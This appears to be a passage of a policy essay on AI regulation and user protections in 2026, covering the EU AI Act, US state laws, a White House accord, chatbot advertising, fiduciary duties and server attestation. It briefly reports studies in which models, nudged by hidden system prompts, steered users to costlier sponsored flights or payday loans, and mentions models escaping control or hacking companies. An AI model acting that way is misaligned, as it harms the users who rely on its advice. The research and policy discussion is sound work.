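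The developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed, must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act doesn't require an outside audit, although a voluntary code of practice generally calls for external evaluators. The Commission has stronger powers than any auditor who works with the developer's agreement. It can demand documents, have its own experts evaluate the model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to withdraw a model, though existing copies of an open-weight model would stay in use.

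Some of these rules could apply to everyday harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, so if a chatbot's advice put a man in hospital with a bleeding stomach, its developer might have to report the case. But the developer would first have to learn of the injury and connect it to the model, and the report would go to the authorities. The code of practice focuses mainly on biological and other weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation.

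The Act also regulates products. Since August 2026, chatbots have had to tell people that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. Stricter duties will apply to "high-risk" systems, which may include a pharmacy app if it counts as a medical device. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The person asking about two medicines may have to wait until August 2028 for the rules that matter most to them.

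### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. The law does not exempt open-weight models. When a developer releases a model above the threshold, it must publish a report that gives the model's intended uses and a way to contact the company. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe what part outside evaluators played, though they don't have to hire any. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

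New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and amendments the following spring brought it close to California's law. The act creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Both laws are mainly about catastrophes. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also contribute in a listed way, such as by helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot answered 100 million questions about medicines a year and one answer in a million injured somebody, it would injure 100 people a year. None of these injuries would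 count, because they would happen in separate incidents and in a way that isn't on the list.

State lawmakers have good reasons to start with catastrophes, since a court can't do much for the victims of a pandemic afterwards. In a September 2026 letter, the lead lawmakers behind three state frontier-safety laws wrote about models hacking real companies and tricking people into installing malicious software (New York State Assembly, 2026). California deals with some everyday harms separately. SB 243, another law in force since January, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

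Congress had not overridden these state laws by early December 2026. An executive order of December 2025 told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an order can't repeal them. The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because it would license independent organisations to judge whether a very large developer's safety framework is adequate, instead of writing technical standards into law. The bill would settle who may audit, but the assessments would again concern catastrophic risk.

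The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. According to LawAI, a research group on AI law, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws before Trahan agreed to join him. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) notes that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules but that the administration prefers light ones and can veto a bill.

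### The White House accord

The administration has relied on promises instead. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

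1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and after release.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

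The accord had no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They must have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to hold the first board review by then. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The order is also odd, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the minimum standards the auditor would check.

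Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This falls well short of accountability by Bovens's definition, because the auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, which means the company is explaining its conduct to part of itself. The accord states that turning the steps into law may make sense later. For now, a company that falsely claimed to comply might face a suit like those that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October over its safety claims.

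The accord's controls cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways. An auditor already inside OpenAI could also check how ChatGPT answers questions about medicines, but the accord's priorities give no reason to expect this. Moonshot and Z.AI, which make some of the strongest open-weight models, didn't sign.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Outside audit | Harms it mainly covers |
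|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, all general-purpose models | In force | Not required | Copyright infringement, and poor information for companies that build on models |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | In force | Not required, but the Commission can evaluate a model | Large-scale risks, with incident reports that can concern one person's injury |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Not required | Catastrophes |
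| New York's RAISE Act | Begins 1 January 2027 | Not required | Catastrophes |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Promised by six companies | Cyberattacks, weapons and models exceeding their permitted access |

### Amodei's proposal and regulatory capture

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposes turning much of this into federal law. The proposal has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on using AI to build better AI, and pacing the frontier. Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the model. The government could block a release, or even training, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. After building a much stronger model, a company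 would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next one.

David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established companies shape to keep out competitors. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs but that the plan wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Fixed costs do favour large companies. If a year of required testing costs $5 million, a company with $500 million in revenue spends 1% of it on testing, while a company with $10 million spends half.

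The thresholds determine how many small companies would pay. Anthropic's June 2026 framework covered models above 10²⁵ calculations, but only from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in research spending, according to Quartz (2026). The company with $10 million in revenue would be exempt unless it spent more than $1 billion on research, and so would a pharmacy chain that only fine-tunes a model. In October, Sacks warned that a later bill, which he attributed to Anthropic, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A threshold based on computing alone would catch more companies every year as computing gets cheaper. Adding a revenue test, or raising the threshold over time, would solve most of that problem.

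The charge is stronger in the case of open-weight developers. If a regulator allows a capable model as a monitored service but not as a download, closed companies lose a competitor and users may lose a cheaper product. That could happen even if Anthropic is sincere and the regulator is right about the danger.

Other parts of the proposal are hard to explain as self-interest. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Amodei says states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and opposes any weakening of liability. A company that complied with the new rules could still be sued for negligence. OpenAI's June proposal looks more self-interested. It gives far more detail on overriding state laws than on how to measure risk or who would do the assessments, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance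 of Frontier AI* (2026).

Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants regulation but argues against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it. That seems the right response to the charge of regulatory capture, since a rule can be useful even if it was suggested by a company that would benefit from it. Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, supports the risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, but would prefer to pause AI research and development while negotiating with China.

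Ordinary users probably benefit most from the public incident reports and the preservation of liability. The testing targets much larger dangers than bad advice about painkillers.

### Researchers, employees and incident reports

University researchers, like auditors, can find faults in chatbots, but a researcher who sends thousands of questions about overdoses can look like a would-be poisoner, and the company may close the account. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues warned that companies' terms of service deter such work. Some companies run access programmes for selected researchers, but they can exclude people they expect to be critical.

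Longpre and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow ordinary rules for disclosing faults. They also asked companies to protect those researchers' accounts from suspension, with an independent body such as a university deciding who qualifies, so that a company couldn't pick only friendly testers. Criminals could try to pose as researchers, but the protection would cover only people who reported their findings responsibly and did no harm. A company could still suspend an account while it investigated, provided the researcher could appeal.

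A follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), proposed a standard form for reporting faults and a centre to pass reports to every company affected. The centre would be particularly useful for open-weight models, whose developers often don't know who has built on them. If it had a list of hosts and deployers, it could notify all of them when a fault was reported.

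Employees often know about a fault before any outsider does. In 2024 it emerged that OpenAI had made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their shares if they criticised the company. It dropped the terms after a public outcry. SB 53 now forbids frontier developers from punishing staff who work on serious safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. But an engineer in California who reports that a chatbot often gets ordinary drug interactions wrong would probably have to rely on more general employment law. The EU has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

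Authorities could use incident reports to spot patterns that no single user can see. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger. New York's law allows 72 hours. California also accepts reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents, such as a death after a developer loses control of a model. The US system for medicines is much better, because a patient who suspects a side effect can report it directly to the Food and Drug Administration without proving the cause. A similar office for chatbots could notice 100 separate bleeds even if none of the victims sued.

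### What auditors and outsiders can each check

An auditor can read a company's logs and internal emails but needs the company's permission or legal authority. Anyone can examine published weights, but they are only the end product of training and don't record what happened along the way. According to Apollo, the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than the final model, so testing that model couldn't have caught it.

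Each group can make the other's work more useful. Suppose an outsider wants to show that a model gives a dangerous answer to fewer than one in a million questions about medicines. If a tester asks n randomly chosen questions and sees no dangerous answers, the tester can be 95% confident that

rate of dangerous answers < 3 ÷ n

The tester would therefore need about three million clean answers. At the average open-model price that Eastwood reported, generating them would cost about $700, although checking them would cost more. Choosing the questions is harder, because the formula works only if they resemble what people really ask. The company has logs that show what people ask, and an auditor could use them to prepare a realistic set of questions, then publish the set without anything that identifies users. Outsiders could then run those questions on the weights and check the auditor's figures,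 which nobody could do with the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

Outsiders can also show auditors what to look for. Cyberey and colleagues found racial bias inside Saul-7B but could not tell whether it had affected anyone. An auditor with access to a product built on that model could check the product's real decisions for the same bias and find out whether the company had corrected it.

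Publishing an audited model's weights also lets a buyer check that a host is running the model the auditor approved. But that approval doesn't carry over to fine-tuned versions. The pharmacy chain would need a new audit of its own app, and another after any major change.

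## Rights and technical guarantees that users hold directly

The pharmacy chain's customers can't order an audit of its app, but they could still have their own rights against the chain, such as a right to advice that puts their interests first or a right to delete their conversations. Neither right would depend on whether the model's weights were public. Advertising is a good test of such rights because it gives a company a reason to prefer an answer that is worse for the user.

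### Advertising in chatbots

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads on American adults who used ChatGPT's free plan or its cheapest paid plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI (2026) promised to label the ads, keep them separate from the answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT says. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and reactions to ads, but advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks. People on the free plan can avoid ads by accepting fewer daily messages. During the test OpenAI kept ads away from health topics, so the person asking about two medicines shouldn't have seen a painkiller ad.

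ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its annualised revenue at $1 billion by the end of August, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported in October that more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. Over a billion people use ChatGPT each week, so that revenue is less than a dollar per user per year. OpenAI would therefore risk a lot of trust for little money if it sold influence over answers today, but the temptation to do so will grow if advertising revenue grows.

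Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, found that the major companies with ads in their AI products kept a visible boundary between ads and answers. Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads altogether. The harder problem is checking that a commercial deal hasn't affected the answer itself. Qiu and Mei define such influence as a difference between two probabilities:

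commercial influence = probability of recommending a product with the intervention − probability without it

Someone who has the weights and the system prompt can run the model with and without instructions to serve ads and measure how its answers change. A ChatGPT user sees only one answer and has nothing to compare it with. Qiu and Mei cite research in which people often failed to notice ads woven into a chatbot's text. Ordinary capability tests may not reveal the ads either, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a model to serve ads lowered its performance by only about 2% on certain benchmarks.

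*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models favour a sponsor. Twenty-three models acted as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that encouraged but did not require them to favour certain airlines. Each model chose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

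These were simulations, so they don't show that ChatGPT's real ads affect its answers. But one suggestion in a hidden prompt was enough to change the model's answers, so a dishonest deployer could do the same with little effort.

Open weights don't prevent this. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten open-weight models, which recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials. The rate fell to 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Anyone can use this defence if they suspect a conflict of interest and the deployer lets the model see the cheaper flights. It is less useful to someone who has no good option to compare. When users described financial distress and the system prompt promoted payday lenders, the same ten models recommended such loans in 95.8% of trials.

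### A duty of loyalty

A doctor who prescribes the worse of two drugs because its maker pays a commission breaks a duty to the patient. Lawyers call someone with such a duty a fiduciary. Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed extending the idea to companies that hold people's data, and summarised the argument on his blog, Balkinization (2015). Professionals ask their patients and clients to trust them, and those people depend on their expertise and can't monitor them. Balkin argued that users are in much the same position with many online services, so those services should be "information fiduciaries", though perhaps with narrower duties than a doctor's.

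Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog worked out what the duty would require in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2022). A company couldn't design its tools or use data in ways that conflict with the best interests of the people who trust it. The duty would arise when a company invites someone's trust, the person makes themselves vulnerable as a result, and the company controls what they see and what happens to their data. It would apply, for example, when a customer tells a pharmacy chain's app about an illness. If the app then recommended the chain's own painkiller at $9 over an identical one at $4, the chain would probably be in breach.

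Richards and Hartzog chose a duty to serve users' best interests over a duty to obey them. A lawyer must generally follow a client's wishes, but a trustee can refuse to buy a teenager a sports car. They think most internet users need the trustee's kind of protection. The drawback is that users and companies can disagree about what is good for the user. Many people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o wanted the warmth that OpenAI's critics considered dangerous, and a best-interests duty might have given OpenAI another reason to withdraw the model.

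Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known objection to the information fiduciary proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. The directors of an American company already owe duties to its shareholders. If an ad that harms users would raise profits, the directors can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, quotes their charge that the proposal could work only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders".

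I don't think this part of the objection succeeds. Directors must already obey many laws that reduce profits, and a duty to users would be another. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that companies in healthcare and finance owe duties to shareholders as well as to patients and clients, and that the duties to patients and clients sometimes take priority.

Khan and Pozen's more serious worry, as Pozen (2019) summarised it in *Balkanization on Balkinization*, is that the proposal could make people complacent about the power of large platforms. A judge can tell a company to treat its users loyally, but the company would still be just as large and still depend on advertising. It's also hard to say what loyalty means for a business that makes money by selling access to its users' attention.

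Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that fiduciary duty suits AI better than it suited social media. Platforms such as Facebook had no defined purpose, and users didn't really delegate anything to them. Companies now market AI systems as advisers, therapists and agents, roles much closer to the relationships that fiduciary law already covers. That seems right for a health app or an agent with access to someone's bank account, but less so for a chatbot used to write a limerick.

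### Agents that spend the user's money

Loyalty matters more when an AI agent acts for the user, because the user may never see the alternatives. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and $450, and buys it at $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

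Greenwood, in *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, describes a man who asks an agent for the best dishwasher for his needs and budget. A loyal agent would compare the machines on his criteria, but two loyal agents could still choose different ones, so a bad recommendation wouldn't prove that an agent was disloyal.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would place the duty on developers and deployers, since software has no money to pay a judgment. Companies would have to:

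- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent;
- avoid steering users towards their own or their partners' products when this materially harms the user;
- use the data the agent collects only for the user's task, unless the user agrees to more;
- get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions.

They argue that disclosure isn't enough, because a user who knows about a deal with a seller still can't see the offers the agent rejected. They also don't expect private lawsuits to enforce the duty. A shopper who overpaid by $25 won't know it and wouldn't sue over that amount anyway, but 100,000 such shoppers would lose $2.5 million in total.

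The proposal covers a developer only when the developer controls the agent. It would therefore usually not cover a developer that publishes weights for others to run, and the duty would fall on the company offering the agent. That is sensible, but a person who runs an agent at home would have nobody to hold to that duty.

American courts are unlikely to create this duty from existing agency law, so Genasci Smith and colleagues want legislation. Senator Mark Warner has introduced the main federal bill, the AI AGENT Act. His office's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) would let every user of a large online platform appoint an outside agent to deal with the platform on the same terms as the user. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* notes that "large" means at least 50 million American customers or subscribers, and that the draft relies on some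 things that don't exist yet.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, the version of the bill introduced on 21 July would forbid agents from self-dealing or using people's data for advertising, and no contract could waive these duties. Agent providers would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law and could remove them from the register for breaking the rules. These rules would help users who know nothing about AI. The bill would also make it easier to leave a platform's own agent for a better one. But the Senate hasn't passed the bill, and the text doesn't settle who pays when an agent misunderstands an instruction and books the wrong hotel.

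### Rules against deception

American users already have some protection against companies that lie to them, because the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024, it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its answers were as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits.

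Genasci Smith and colleagues observe that the FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned false claims about what a product can do rather than hidden conflicts of interest. Still, the FTC can enforce a company's public promises about advertising. If OpenAI secretly let advertisers change ChatGPT's answers, it would be breaking its promise to users, though it could avoid that charge by openly changing its policy first. An individual can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the FTC Act or force the agency to open a case. Many state consumer laws do allow private suits.

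### Seeing, deleting and moving conversations

In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand a copy of the data a company holds about them, ask the company to delete it, and take the data they provided with them to another company. Regulators have enforced the GDPR against companies that make chatbots. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there. OpenAI restored it about a month later, after publishing more information about its use of data and giving Europeans a form to object to the use of their data in training. In 2025 the same authority fined Luka, which makes the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million.

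Using these rights takes little skill, since ChatGPT and its main rivals have export and delete buttons, but deletion is less complete than it sounds. In May 2025 a judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted or expected the company to delete within 30 days. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September. If a company has already trained a model on a conversation, removing what the model learned is harder than deleting the transcript.

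Open weights make deletion even harder because the developer can't reach copies that others have downloaded. The Swiss developers of Apertus, a publicly funded open model, have an unusual partial solution. They publish a file that reflects the deletion requests they have received, and advise everyone running the model to download the file every six months and use it to filter personal data out of the answers. This can protect the person who asked for the deletion only if those running the model follow the advice.

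Data portability makes it somewhat easier to leave a chatbot service. Someone can download years of ChatGPT conversations as a file, but other companies don't have to make good use of it. The GDPR's portability right also covers data the user provided more clearly than conclusions the company drew from it, such as a saved note that the user is probably diabetic. Companies have a commercial reason to help people switch to their products. In March 2026 Anthropic offered people moving to Claude a prompt for getting their old chatbot to write out what it had saved about them, which they could then paste into Claude. Almost anyone can do this, but it transfers only a summary, which doesn't preserve the relationship that some GPT-4o users were trying to save.

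### California's law on companion chatbots

SB 243 lets people sue companies that injure them by breaking the act, a right that is rare in American AI law. According to California State Assembly staff, they can seek a court order to stop the violation, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. This minimum makes small claims worth bringing. If a similar rule applied to AI agents, a shopper who lost $25 because an agent acted against their interests would have much more reason to sue.

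The duties are fairly modest. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*, besides having the procedure for suicidal thoughts, a company must tell people that a companion chatbot is an AI if they could reasonably mistake it for a human, and warn that it may not suit some minors. From July 2027, companies must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. California Legislature's *CA SB243* requires them to measure suicidal thinking with evidence-based methods, so outsiders may eventually be able to compare products.

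The law applies to anyone who makes a companion chatbot available to users, not only to developers, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. This is its most important feature for open-weight models, because a start-up that builds a virtual girlfriend on a free model has the same duties as a company that trained its own. The user doesn't need to work out which model the chatbot uses.

The law's scope is its main weakness. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to remain unclear whether general-purpose chatbots count as companions. The definition excludes chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so the pharmacy app probably falls outside it. No court seems to have awarded damages under the law yet.

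On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). A company that checks ages may have to collect more personal data from adults, while one that doesn't will have to treat them like teenagers. The laws signed that day also include limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Further bills on chatbots were still awaiting Newsom's decision in mid-September (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

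### Proving what a server does with a question

A legal right to privacy helps after a company has misused someone's data. It would be better if the company couldn't misuse the data in the first place. Running a model at home achieves this, but most people can't run a large one. Attestation is a way of getting some of the same protection from somebody else's computer. It works roughly as follows:

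1. The company publishes the software that its servers will run. It also records a fingerprint of that software, a short number calculated from the code, in a public log that nobody can secretly edit. Changing even one character of the software would change the fingerprint.
2. When a server starts, a security chip inside it calculates the fingerprint of the software that is actually loading.
3. The chip signs this fingerprint with a secret key that never leaves the hardware. It also signs a fresh encryption key that belongs to that server.
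4. The user's phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint appears in the public log.
5. If both checks succeed, the phone encrypts the question so that only that server can read it. If either fails, the phone doesn't send the question.

Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Its servers discard each request after answering it, and the published software gives Apple staff no way to log in and read it. Requests also pass through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address. Apple lets outside researchers inspect the software and offers up to $1 million to anyone who finds a serious enough flaw.

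The person asking about two medicines gets this protection without knowing it exists, because the phone checks the server every time and a few experts check the software on everyone's behalf. It is among the best protections available to people without technical skill.

Confer, a chatbot from Signal's creator Moxie Marlinspike, applied the idea to a complete chat service around the start of 2026. It runs open-weight models on attested servers and encrypts saved conversations with keys that stay with the user. Outsiders can build the published code and check that its fingerprint matches the one the server reports. At launch, unlimited use cost $35 a month, which is more than most people will pay for privacy. Closed models can use attestation too, and Google announced a similar system for its Gemini models in November 2025.

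Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is any good. A perfectly private server could still wrongly tell a user on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe, and attestation would confirm only that the answer came from the approved model. A system prompt that favoured a sponsor would also pass attestation if it were part of the approved software. Someone could then discover the bias, provided the company published the prompt.

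Open weights and attestation work well together. If the attested fingerprint covers the weights and the system prompt, users can be sure that a host hasn't swapped the model for a cheaper one. If the weights are also public, anyone can test that exact model for bad advice. With a closed model, attestation lets users confirm that the server is running the same model as yesterday, but outsiders still can't examine it.

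The proof also depends on the hardware. In October 2025 researchers showed that an attack called TEE.fail could let someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors and forge attestations. The attack could also undermine the protection of Nvidia's AI chips. It didn't target Apple's servers, which use Apple's own chips, but Apple's users still rely on the company to build its chips honestly and to write the iPhone software that checks the attestations. Attestation also doesn't compensate users if someone steals their conversations.

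### Asking the public about a model's rules

None of these protections gives users a say in how a model behaves. Two developers have experimented with asking the public. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and compared a model trained on it with one trained on Anthropic's own list.

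The two lists overlapped by about half. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and the model trained on it showed less social bias on a standard test while doing equally well at language and mathematics. So public input needn't make a model worse. Because of this work, Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to Claude's constitution, but it didn't adopt the public's whole list.

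In 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 1,000 people in various countries on its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. It asked them to judge possible answers to contentious questions, then compared their judgements with the Spec. The judgements mostly matched the Spec. Where they didn't, OpenAI accepted some changes, postponed others and rejected a few.

In both cases the company chose the participants and the questions, and decided which results to use. The participants could not compel it to do anything, and a user who dislikes the outcome can only complain again or leave. Just Security recommends "user councils" alongside outside boards with binding powers. A council of ordinary users would constrain OpenAI if it could, for example, block a change to ChatGPT's advertising rules. It would also need access to information and its own staff, or it would mostly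 approve whatever the company proposed.

### Models that the public pays for

Governments could instead pay for models that don't have to make a profit. Schneier and Sanders (2024) argue in *Trust Issues* that democratic governments and civil society should build AI as a public good, and that such models would be "subject to public will". They cite BLOOM, built by an international research collaboration, and SEA-LION, built by Singapore's government for Southeast Asian languages.

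Apertus is a more recent example. Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They published the weights, the training code and the means of reconstructing the training data. They trained the model on about 15 trillion word fragments from more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh, which has too few speakers to interest most companies. People who can't run it themselves can use it through Public AI, a non-profit chat service.

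It is not a frontier model. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, so the usual rule of thumb gives

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

Apertus was trained with less computing power than the EU's threshold for the most capable models, and companies have since trained much larger ones. It can serve Romansh speakers and researchers well, but someone with a difficult medical question would probably get a better answer from a commercial chatbot. Public funding removes the pressure to sell ads but doesn't provide as much computing power as a company can buy with billions.

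Swiss voters have more power over Apertus than ChatGPT's users have over ChatGPT. Parliament helps fund the universities that developed the model and can question how they spend the money. Citizens can also force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 signatures, though this would be a very slow way to correct a chatbot's advice. People outside Switzerland have no vote, but they can copy the model and change it.

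A public developer may owe an injured user less than a commercial developer would, because the EU's liability exclusion for non-commercial open-source software might cover a university that gives its model away. Although a parliament can demand a better model, it can also decline to fund the next one.
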